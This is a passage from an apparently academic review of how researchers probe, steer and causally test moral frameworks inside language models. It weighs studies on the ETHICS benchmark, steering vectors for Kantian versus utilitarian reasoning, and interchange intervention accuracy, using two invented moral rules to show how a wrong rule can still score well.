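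The seatbelt twins are more relevant. Act utilitarianism gives the agent's own well-being the same weight as anyone else's, so an equal risk should count equally whoever bears it. The researchers tested 14 models with and without the word "morally" in the prompt. In 11 of the 28 combinations, the model's preference was stronger when the harm fell on someone else, and in none was it weaker. This is some evidence against act utilitarianism in those models, but it isn't conclusive. A model might predict worse injuries for a child than for an adult, and a prompt without "morally" may not call for a moral verdict. The evidence also comes from the models' answers, not their components.

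Dasdan and colleagues propose a standard called *mechanistic alignment*. A model meets it if the features that carry ethically relevant information cause its moral conclusions, even when the wording changes. The standard is sensible, and it allows for moral reasoning that is spread across medical, legal and social features. But two models could meet it while following different principles, because they could rely on different sets of ethically relevant facts. One model's conclusions might depend only on how many people will live, while the other's might also depend on whether somebody's death is a means of saving others.

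Researchers could adapt minimal pairs to test for the difference. One set of pairs would change only whether a death is a means or a side effect, with five lives at stake each time. Another would change only the number of lives, from two to five. If the model had no preference in the first set, researchers would have nothing to trace, but this would be evidence against a constraint on harm as a means. If the model had a preference in both sets, the located heads might well contribute to both, since they seem to contribute to almost every evaluation. Researchers would then need to look at earlier components, where information about means and numbers may still be separate. They could change the number inside the network from five to two, once when the death is a means and once when it is a side effect. If the model followed a constraint on harm as a means with a threshold of five, the verdict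 should change from "permitted" to "forbidden" in the first case and stay the same in the second.

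## Reading and steering moral frameworks in hidden states

Liga and colleagues traced a model's verdicts back to attention heads. Other researchers have started from moral theories, such as deontology and utilitarianism, and looked for corresponding directions in the hidden states. They find these directions with probes or by comparing averages, then steer the model along them to see how they affect its answers.

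### What a probe learns

To train a probe, researchers run a model on labelled texts and record its hidden state h for each text at one layer, usually at the last token. They then choose a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

P(label is 1) = σ(w · h + b)

is high for texts labelled 1 and low for texts labelled 0. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model itself does not change. The probe's accuracy is the share of new texts that it labels correctly, and w is a direction in the hidden states.

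High accuracy shows that something in the hidden states predicts the labels. It could be the property the researchers had in mind, or another property that often appears with it in their texts.

Even if a probe detects the right property, the model's verdicts may not depend on it. For example, a model that reads a story about a doctor named Maria has to keep track of her name in case it needs to write it later. A probe could probably recover the name, but that wouldn't show that the model judges Maria's conduct by it.

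### What the ETHICS labels mean

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes for five "frameworks" in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took their labels from the ETHICS benchmark, which Liga and colleagues also used. ETHICS has a subset for each framework, and the question in the prompts differs between subsets.

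| Subset | Content of the prompt | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | a scenario and an excuse | Should this scenario occur? |
| Utilitarianism | a pleasant and an unpleasant scenario | Which is preferable? |
| Virtue | a behaviour and a character trait | Does the behaviour reflect the trait? |
| Justice | a scenario | Is it just? |
| Commonsense | a scenario | Is it morally acceptable? |

A probe trained on one subset learns to predict the right answers to that subset's question. The "deontology" probe therefore learns something like the difference between good and bad excuses, on which deontology and utilitarianism usually agree. It does not learn to distinguish deontological from utilitarian reasoning.

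The "utilitarianism" probe fits its name even less well. Suppose one scenario is finding a seat on a crowded train and the other is standing for an hour. A utilitarian, a Kantian and an egoist would all prefer the seat. Neither scenario involves choosing between acts or gaining at another person's expense. Utilitarians do need to rank events by pleasantness, but a probe trained on such pairs could detect that ranking without detecting the utilitarian principle.

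In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model encodes fixed traits of character more readily than complex evaluations of outcomes. The test items may also explain the difference. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) used a sample of ETHICS in which about 88% of the virtue items had the same right answer. If the proportion was similar in Xu and colleagues' data, a probe could score about 88% on virtue by always giving that answer. The same strategy would score only about 50% on utilitarianism, because Xu and colleagues randomised the order of the two scenarios. The utilitarianism probe would then be about 34 points above its baseline, compared with about 7 for the virtue probe.

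### Testing a probe on another subset

Xu and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one subset works on the others, as might be expected if a model had only a single "good or bad" dimension. They probed about two-thirds of the way through each model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe scored 67% on virtue, but the commonsense probe scored only 51% on justice, which is close to guessing. How well a probe transferred between two subsets also depended on which one it was trained on. They conclude that the model does not reduce ethics to one dimension.

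Some of these failures would occur even if it did. The right answer to a virtue item is "yes" when the behaviour is cruel and the trait is cruelty, so a probe for goodness would do badly on those items. The failure to transfer from commonsense to justice is better evidence, since acceptable scenarios are usually just. But the two subsets differ in their wording, and a probe that relies on the wording of one will fail on the other.

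The probes' confidence stayed high when their predictions were wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the frameworks share features, but it could also be a fault of the probes, because a simple classifier can assign very high confidence to its predictions on inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Conflict between two probes

Xu and colleagues also asked whether a model's answers are less stable when the deontology and utilitarianism probes disagree. If p_d and p_u are the probabilities that the two probes assign to label 1, their conflict score is

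C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

The quantity c measures a probe's confidence. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.1, both have a confidence of 0.8, so C = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they give 0.9 and 0.5, the second has a confidence of 0, so C = 0.

To measure instability, they generated ten answers to each prompt and calculated the entropy of the choices, which is 0 if all ten agree and 1 if they split evenly between two options. Conflict correlated with entropy in all three models tested (r = 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B). So conflict accounts for about 8 to 13% of the variation in entropy.

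Hard or ambiguous scenarios could cause both the disagreement between probes and the unstable answers, without two moral theories competing inside the model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and did not control for difficulty. The meaning of the utilitarianism probe's output is also unclear on some prompts. The probe was trained to predict whether the first of two scenarios is the pleasant one. It still produces a number for a prompt about an excuse, but we have no reason to interpret that number as a utilitarian verdict on the excuse.

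Two later checks by the same researchers make the results look even weaker. When they reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones, so the probes were partly tracking surface features of the ETHICS templates. The researchers also steered the models along the probes' directions, which changed how often a model chose option A over option B but did not make its answers more accurate. The directions may partly encode an answer's position.

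The transfer patterns accurately describe how these probes perform on ETHICS, but given the results of the rewording test, they are weak evidence about how the models represent moral theories. Xu and colleagues still regard the patterns as sound descriptions of the models.

### Foundations are not theories

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that six moral "frameworks" have largely separate directions. These are the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of people's moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson uses "framework" to mean "foundation", and explains in a footnote that it does not mean a position such as deontology.

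The study used three models that had not been trained to follow instructions. For each foundation, a probe learned to separate 32 moral sentences from 32 neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The average cosine similarity between two probes' directions was about 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

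The six directions also span five dimensions by the study's measure. This is uninformative because five is the maximum for six directions after subtracting their average, and six random directions would also reach it.

The moral directions overlap slightly, and they seem to have something in common, because six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, had an average similarity of only 0.013. The moral directions might share a link to morality, but Reblitz-Richardson notes that the common element might also be emotional charge. Similarity also depends heavily on the comparison texts, and the average for the non-moral probes rose to 0.53 when they all used the same set of neutral sentences.

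Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes to separate neutral sentences from dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse breaking protocol to give a dying patient a painkiller. The directions for the two foundations explained about 12% of each dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself. But the other 88% could reflect anything that distinguishes these dilemmas from neutral text, and the experiment did not test how the model resolves them.

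Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, went further by testing whether directions for moral foundations affect answers. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To find a direction for each of five foundations, they took the average hidden state for about 200 scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for a comparison set.

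They first checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the seven models without further training, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed some separation between relevant posts and comparison posts. At the layer where the separation was largest, the two groups were 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations apart, so they overlapped considerably.

Yu and colleagues then added each direction to the hidden state while the model answered a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations, the score for the relevant foundation rose almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. After further training to follow instructions, the average slope of this relationship rose from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B but fell to between a half and a quarter of its earlier value in the Qwen models. They also steered with small groups of sparse autoencoder features,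 which had a larger effect than the original direction in 17 of 20 combinations.

These results show that the directions can change questionnaire answers. But they do not reveal which principle a model follows, because people with the same moral foundations can follow different principles. In Footbridge, concern for others is a reason both to save the five people and not to push the stranger. A model that puts more weight on care might move towards either verdict, and the questionnaire would not show which.

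### Moral theories in written reasoning

Huang and colleagues had models reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps. Another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five moral theories, including Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time. It stayed the same through all four steps in only 16 to 18% of the answers.

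The leading theory typically received only about 35 points, so a small change in emphasis could put another in front without a real change in moral outlook. The instructions may also have caused some of these frequent changes. All three models in the main analysis leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, which told them to consider multiple perspectives.

Human annotators divided the points much as the scoring model did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.86. However, this measure is lenient when the points are spread across several theories. If the model gave 35, 20, 20, 15 and 10 points, an annotator who gave 20 to every theory would score 0.92.

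Huang and colleagues then trained probes to predict the division of points from the hidden state at the end of each step. Compared with a baseline that used only the step number, the best probe reduced the error by 22% in Llama-3.3-70B and by 17% in Qwen2.5-72B. But the model had already written the step, so the probe could have been using words such as "duty" in that text. Its success doesn't show that the hidden state contained a moral theory that caused the model to write those words.

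The steering experiments used the difference between answers that kept one leading theory and answers that switched. At the layers where the probes worked best, steering had inconsistent effects. Before steering, consistent answers were more accurate than switching ones by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 points in Llama. Steering widened the gap to 4.0 points in Qwen but reduced it to −0.2 in Llama. The steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which could account for some of the change.

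Huang and colleagues also report that steering could reduce switching by 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen. These figures are upper bounds because the researchers altered stored hidden states and applied a probe to the result, without generating new text. The largest estimated reductions came at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the layers where the probes were most accurate (63 and 17). The layers where probes best detect a framework may therefore be poor places to steer it.

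In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues tried three kinds of persuasion on 40 of the answers. The models changed their judgment in 88% of attempts when the original reasoning had switched between theories, and in 68% when it had not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the significance test seems to have treated three attempts on the same answer as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

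### What steering adds

Steering replaces a hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. If adding v makes the answers more utilitarian, then v can cause utilitarian answers, but this doesn't show that the model uses v without steering. Its unsteered utilitarian answers could have a different cause.

Removing the direction is a better test of ordinary use, provided that the removal does not simply disrupt the model.

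*Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) is an early example of steering between moral theories. Tlaie used a small model, Gemma-2B, and two prompts, one stating that only moral duties matter and the other that only consequences do. The method made the model's activity more like its activity on one prompt and less like its activity on the other. Two larger models then classified the steered answers by ethical school.

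The answers shifted in the expected directions, especially when Tlaie intervened in early or late layers. But in the published example, about whether to report a criminal parent, the model recommended reporting the parent with both kinds of steering and without steering, and only its reasons changed. We would expect this if steering changed how the model justified a verdict but not the rule that produced it.

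Later work made the interventions more precise. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) scored each neuron by how closely its weights aligned with a framework's direction, and used the scores to choose which neurons to adjust. They also set the strength of the adjustments separately for neurons and attention, and for utilitarianism and deontology.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) separated the style of a moral question from the verdict by using questions about rules and questions about consequences, each including acts to permit and acts to prohibit. It found one direction for style and another for the verdict. Each carried almost no information about the other (correlations below 0.04), so a probe along the style direction could hardly have predicted a verdict. Yet steering along that direction changed the verdicts by more than one standard deviation.

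This is stronger evidence of influence than a change in stated reasons. However, Shi describes the result as sensitivity to reasoning style and declines to call it internalised normative reasoning. Shi is right to be cautious, because a model can distinguish questions about rules from questions about consequences, and answer them differently, without having a general policy for cases where a rule and the consequences conflict.

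### Two theories with almost the same direction

A steering direction can also raise the score for its target framework without being specific to that framework. Suppose a "Kantian" direction raises a score for Kantian reasoning from 0.3 to 0.5. If it raises the score for utilitarian reasoning by the same amount, it may only be making the model's answers more philosophical. Comparing it with a random direction might not reveal this, because the random direction might not raise either score.

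Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested for this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To build each direction, they compared a model's hidden states under an instruction to apply a framework with its hidden states under a neutral instruction. They did this for Kantian deontology and for act utilitarianism, and a language model scored every answer for both, from 0 to 1. Their measure of specificity is

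(Kantian score with the Kantian direction) − (Kantian score with the utilitarian direction),

averaged with the equivalent difference for utilitarian scores. If the two directions have the same effects, the result is zero.

Instructions separated the frameworks very well. Asking for one raised its score and lowered the other's, for a combined difference of between 0.75 and 1. Steering hardly separated them. In the main experiment, specificity was below 1/12, the smallest difference that Xu and Sun considered useful, at every setting. At the stronger setting, the Kantian and utilitarian directions produced word-for-word identical answers in a twentieth to a third of cases, a finding that doesn't depend on how the answers are scored.

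The reason is that the two directions are nearly the same. We can write them as

- Kantian direction = s + d
- utilitarian direction = s − d

where s is what they share and d is what distinguishes them. In these models, d accounted for only 5 to 8% of each direction's squared length. For example, if s = (0.97, 0) and d = (0, 0.25), the directions are (0.97, 0.25) and (0.97, −0.25), which have a cosine similarity of about 0.88. The shared part resembled the effect of an instruction to apply an ethical framework without naming one.

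The method can separate some concepts. Directions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had much less in common than those for moral theories, and at twice their natural strength they moved answers towards the intended tone in all three models. So a general weakness of steering does not fully explain the failure with moral theories.

One remedy is to steer along d alone, as researchers do when they subtract one framework from the other. Steering at d's natural strength recovered only about 10% of the separation that instructions produced, no more than a random direction did. Random directions of that size lowered utilitarian scores more than Kantian scores, so even a meaningless disturbance could make a model look more Kantian. Stronger steering along d recovered between 25% and 40% of the separation before answer quality fell too far. Yuan and colleagues' method uses a similar direction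 but adjusts many components, so this result doesn't show that their method fails.

Xu and Sun also copied the last prompt token's hidden states at every layer from a run with the instruction into a run without it. This reproduced the model's next-token predictions but recovered at most a tenth of the separation in the full answer. A model can attend to the words of an instruction in its prompt throughout its answer, and copying one token's states does not supply those words. Most of the probes and steering directions in this section come from the last token alone, so they could miss much of what makes a model reason in a Kantian or utilitarian way.

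The study's main experiment used only eight new situations, with 24 more for a repeat of one setting. Two models' scores for how Kantian the answers were agreed only weakly, although both sets of scores led to the same conclusions about specificity. The scores also measured the reasons in an answer, so they could have missed a direction's effect on the verdict.

### Knowing a framework and using it

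Three claims need different evidence: that a model knows a framework, that a direction for the framework can influence its verdicts, and that its ordinary verdicts depend on that direction.

The best evidence that models know the difference between Kantian and utilitarian reasoning comes from how they respond to Xu and Sun's instructions. Models that can apply either kind of reasoning to new situations on request must represent the difference somehow. The ETHICS probes add little to this evidence, because their labels do not distinguish the theories and their predictions change with the wording.

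There is less evidence that these directions influence what a model says. Steering with Shi's style direction changed verdicts, but the published example from Tlaie shows only a change in reasons. Neither result establishes that a model uses a moral theory without steering. Liga and colleagues came closer to testing ordinary use by removing the direction for moral words, but that direction concerns whether a matter is moral, not which theory applies.

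A better experiment would use the four cases from the section on verdicts, without naming any theory in the prompt. Suppose a model's verdict is that pushing the man to save five is wrong. Researchers could remove the direction that distinguishes Kantian from utilitarian reasoning, and compare the effect with that of removing other directions of similar size. If only the first removal changed the verdict to acceptable, the original verdict probably depended on something this direction encodes.

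That would be evidence that the model uses the direction, but it would still be consistent with several principles. The direction might encode the fact that the man's death is a means, a general aversion to killing, or the influence of words such as "dignity".

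## Testing whether a network computes a given moral algorithm

Removing or steering a direction can show that a verdict depends on it. But a moral principle specifies how several considerations combine, so testing for a principle requires a hypothesis about the whole computation. *Causal abstraction* is a way to test such hypotheses. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables match parts of the network, and changing a variable affects the algorithm's answer in the same way that changing the matching part affects the network's answer. This method is close to the structural test that Evans and Davies proposed for tacit knowledge, but it produces a score.

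In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) traces the idea to work on how causal models at different levels of detail relate to each other, and dates its use as a score for neural networks to 2021.

### Swapping variables and counting matches

The method has four steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as an algorithm whose inner variables have names, such as "a constraint applies".
2. Match each inner variable to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons or a direction in the hidden state.
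3. Choose two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has for the source. Then run the network on the base, but copy in the matching part's activity from the source.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, and count how often the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Researchers call the swap an *interchange intervention*. In the network, it is ordinary activation patching, but researchers use the algorithm to predict what each patch should do.

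The score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it for one variable in a way that amounts to

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

where n is the number of inputs and the sums run over every base b and source s. N(b, s) is the network's answer to the base after the swap, and H(b, s) is the algorithm's. The bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this, so researchers use a sample of pairs.

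### Two rules that agree in seven cases out of eight

Suppose that three facts about an act could affect a verdict:

- M: the victim is used as a means.
- L: a lie is told.
- K: a catastrophe is averted.

Rule A forbids the act if (M or L) and not K. Rule B permits it if 1 − 2M − 2L + 2K is above zero, where each letter is 1 if true and 0 if false.

| M | L | K | Rule A | B's score | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
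| 0 | 0 | 0 | permitted | 1 | permitted |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | permitted | 3 | permitted |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | forbidden | −1 | forbidden |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | forbidden | −1 | forbidden |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | permitted | 1 | permitted |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | permitted | 1 | permitted |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | forbidden | −3 | forbidden |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | permitted | −1 | forbidden |

The rules disagree only in the last row. Suppose a ship's captain lies to a passenger to get him to stand where his body will plug a leak, which stops the ship from poisoning a city's water. Rule A permits this because averting a catastrophe suspends both constraints. Rule B forbids it because averting a catastrophe outweighs one wrong but not two.

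To test for A, researchers could look for a part of the network that matches the variable "constraint stands", which is true when (M or L) and not K. In the base story, the captain might shove a passenger into the leak to save some cargo. The constraint stands, so A forbids this. In the source story, he does the same to save the city's water, so the constraint no longer stands. If researchers copy the variable's value from the source into the base, A's answer becomes "permitted", although the text still describes a man killed for cargo. If the network also answers "permitted" when they copy the corresponding part, the pair counts as a match.

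The eight cases give 64 pairs of base and source. Suppose a network computes A perfectly and the researchers have found the right part. A's predictions are then 100% accurate. If the researchers take the same part to represent B's score, B's predictions fail only for the eight pairs whose source has all three features, so they are 87.5% accurate. If the researchers choose a part that has no effect on the answer, A's predictions are still 53% accurate, because the base and the source often have the same verdict.

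A wrong rule can therefore score high. If only 1% of the source stories had all three features, B would score 99%. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) recommends ranking rival algorithms by IIA when none of them reaches 100%. That ranking would favour A here, but only if the stories include a case where A and B differ and somebody has thought to test A.

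### What happens if nobody tests lies

Now suppose none of the stories involves a lie. Only four kinds of story remain, and the table shows what each rule predicts after a swap.

| Source story | A's "constraint stands" | B's score | Both predict for any base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody used, no catastrophe averted | no | 1 | permitted |
| Nobody used, catastrophe averted | no | 3 | permitted |
| Victim used, no catastrophe averted | yes | −1 | forbidden |
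| Victim used, catastrophe averted | no | 1 | permitted |

The two rules give the same predictions for all 16 pairs. A network that computes either rule would score 100% for both, so the result would not be evidence for one rule over the other.

Testing an earlier step in the computation does not help. A first computes whether a constraint applies (M or L), then takes account of catastrophes. The corresponding quantity in B is the total weight of the wrongs, 2M + 2L. In cases without lies, these quantities reduce to M and 2M, so whichever one the researchers swap, both rules predict "forbidden" only if the source case involves using a victim and the base case averts no catastrophe.

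Once the stories include lies, swapping these earlier variables can distinguish the two rules even when neither story could do so alone. Suppose that in the source the captain lies to the passenger and uses him to save cargo, and that in the base he averts a catastrophe without wronging anyone. The two rules agree about both stories. But if researchers copy the wrongs from the source into the base, A predicts "permitted", while B's score becomes 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, so it predicts "forbidden".

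Researchers could also ask the model about a story with all three features, but the model might have memorised an answer if the story is well known. The swap adds evidence about where the verdict comes from, because the model could hardly have memorised an answer to a combination that exists only in its hidden states.

### Finding the parts that match

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects within each pair are the same in both pairs or different in both. A pair of circles matches a pair of squares, because each pair contains two objects of the same shape.

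A natural algorithm checks whether each of the two pairs matches, then compares the two results. Researchers could not match the variables holding these results to separate groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the hidden state, which means describing the same vector with a different set of axes. For example, if a variable is stored as the sum of two neurons' activity, it can be read along an axis halfway between the two neurons' axes, but not from either neuron alone.

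The standard way to find the right rotation is *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts the rotation gradually until swapping some of the new coordinates produces the answers the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to also learn how many coordinates to swap, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

A rotation of 512 coordinates takes about 262,000 numbers to describe, and the search adjusts them to make the score as high as possible. Because it can adjust so many numbers, researchers calculate the final score on pairs they held back from the search.

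Some papers, such as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), say that high IIA means the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. The example of A and B casts doubt on this, and so do experiments on very small networks.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation of what a network does. They trained networks small enough to check a huge number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

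The researchers used two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical operation. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its variables. They tried only two algorithms, and both had perfect matches (an IIA of 100%), with 159 different ones in total.

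The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and the neurons.

These numbers are alarming, but many of the explanations differ in ways that do not affect which moral principle the network follows. The same algorithm in two different places counts as two explanations, even though a constraint on lying would be the same constraint wherever a network computed it.

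Some of the different algorithms are also nearly the same. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 logical formulas and found perfect matches for four:

- One formula computes "at least one is on" and "not both are on", and requires both to be true.
- Another computes "both are on" and "neither is on", and requires both to be false. It matches the same neurons with the labels reversed.
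- The remaining two add a check that can never change the answer.

All four use the same information, so at Peacocke's level 1.5 they would count as one.

A more troubling ambiguity is that the same neuron in a circuit from that network can be read as "not both" or "neither", depending on where one draws the line between low and high activity. The neuron's activity falls as more inputs turn on, so it seems to encode how many are on, and each label simplifies that count differently.

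The same thing could happen with rules A and B. In a network that computes B, one part might carry the total weight of the wrongs, which can be 0, 2 or 4. Researchers who set a threshold between 0 and 2 could label this part "a constraint applies" and conclude that they had found rule A. They would discover the mistake only if they copied in the value from a story with two wrongs.

XOR has only four inputs, and every algorithm that computes it gives the same four answers. Moral rules cover an unlimited number of cases, so two rules that match a network equally well in a test can still give different answers in cases the test didn't include.

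### Larger networks

Méloux and colleagues admit that their results may not apply to language models, but think that anyone who believes the problem disappears in larger networks should show why. One reason they give for hope is that networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models use the same components for a great many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations further. However, they are also vastly larger, and in these experiments larger networks had more explanations.

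Studies of larger models have found a similar problem with circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. If that applies to moral verdicts, researchers should begin with cases the model answers confidently, although hard cases are usually the ones that distinguish between principles.

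It is less clear how often different circuits carry out different computations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to analyse a model and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. But it cites work by Bayat Makou and others in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation.

A network can also use several algorithms at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes research on networks trained to do modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2). Small changes in training led to quite different algorithms, known as "Clock" and "Pizza", and some networks ran several imperfect copies in parallel. A language model might likewise contain both A and B, each contributing to the verdict. Better evidence would then show that neither rule alone is the right answer.

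### When any mapping is allowed

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a different problem by asking what happens when the mapping between a hidden state and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. A rotation is a simple mapping, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require simplicity.

They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that does the task, under five assumptions:

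1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers to the task.

The second and third assumptions show roughly why this is possible. Because each story leaves a different hidden state, a complicated enough mapping can identify the story from that state and find the value that any algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, it can set the hidden state to one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, so the reasoning happens in the mapping and the network only has to produce the answer.

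On the seven cases where A and B agree, a network that answers correctly matches both rules, however it reached its verdicts. It could even have memorised the seven answers.

Geiger and colleagues note that philosophers have faced this problem before. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that simple theories of what it takes to implement a computation make implementation trivial. Many philosophers hoped to solve this by requiring the right causes and effects. Sutter and colleagues show that this requirement is not enough if the mapping between system and computation is unrestricted.

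Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names.

With a flexible mapping, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% even in untrained models with random weights. A flexible mapping could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which hadn't learned the task even after full training. With a rotation, IIA rose during training roughly as the largest model learned the task. On the puzzle about pairs of objects, flexible mappings scored over 80% in a network with random weights.

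Given these results, a high IIA can still be evidence about the network, but only to the extent that the mapping could not have produced it by itself.

### Restricting the mapping

The most direct reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings are allowed. They observe that rotations and similar mappings have worked for language models on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. In 2025 they knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a more complicated mapping. But small networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols in a way that no rotation can separate.

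This restriction is very useful for testing claims about moral principles, because a rotation cannot match thousands of individual stories to stored verdicts. If a rotation produces a match on a large and varied set of stories, the network is probably performing much of the computation itself. But failing to find A with a rotation would be weaker evidence against A, because the network might store "a constraint applies" in a more complicated form.

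*Position* (2026) proposes that researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. One obvious assumption to state is the class of allowed mappings. As a further safeguard, researchers can run the same search on copies of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison and notes that it need not take much computation. If the real network scores higher than 20 random ones, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 21.

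However, restricting the mapping does little to rule out the many perfect matches found in tiny networks. Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to groups of neurons, which is stricter than allowing rotations, and still found thousands. Restricting the mapping also doesn't distinguish A from B, because if the test cases include no lies, both rules get a perfect score even with the simplest possible mapping.

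### New stories and new combinations

Another reply is to require the match to hold on inputs that were not used to find the mapping. Sutter and colleagues found that their flexible mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were also new. They conclude that generalisation should be a crucial part of judging a match.

This matters even more for moral principles, because a principle has to cover untested cases. If researchers find the mapping using stories about ships and it also works for stories about hospitals and law courts, it is not fitted only to the ship stories.

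But new settings are not enough, because a thousand new stories about hospitals would leave A and B tied if none of them involved a lie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that if some explanation fits a set of questions perfectly, removing questions can only increase the number of explanations that do. Researchers therefore need to work out which combinations the rival rules disagree on and include them deliberately.

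### Simpler rules

A preference for simplicity helps us reject artificial rules such as quutilitarianism, which agree with an ordinary rule until some arbitrary point. It also allows for mistakes. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input, which it gets wrong. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception would fit the network perfectly, but they suggest that the simple one may still explain more, partly because it may predict better, and that we can then say the network *misrepresents* the odd input.

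Suppose a network fits rule A except that it treats one oddly worded lie as the truth. We could reasonably say that it follows A but misclassified that lie. If it made an exception for every lie told by a doctor, a different rule would be more plausible. We can't distinguish errors from exceptions by simplicity alone.

We also cannot use simplicity to choose between A and B. A is easy to state in words, and many people would find it the more natural principle. But B is a single weighted sum, the kind of calculation neural networks do most easily. Unless we know which kind of simplicity training favours, we cannot assume that the simpler rule is more likely. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that preferring the smallest circuits did not leave a single explanation, and asked why one extra component should be enough to rule out a completely different one.

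### Settling for prediction and control

Some researchers reply that explanations do not have to be unique. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different underlying entities but give the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this comparison and discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and change what a network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but insists on controls and measures of uncertainty. It adds that anyone seeking the one true algorithm first needs evidence that singles it out.

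On this view, a company can use either A or B to predict a model's verdicts about stories without lies. It can also change those verdicts by altering the part of the network that both rules match. It does not have to decide which rule the model follows.

This is sensible, but it means giving up the claim that the model follows A rather than merely behaving as if it did. It also works only for cases within the tested range. Unlike the formulations of mechanics, which agree about every experiment, A and B disagree about the captain who lies to his passenger to save a city. Even someone who cares only about prediction has to find out which rule fits in order to predict the model's verdict on the captain.

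### A test for moral rules

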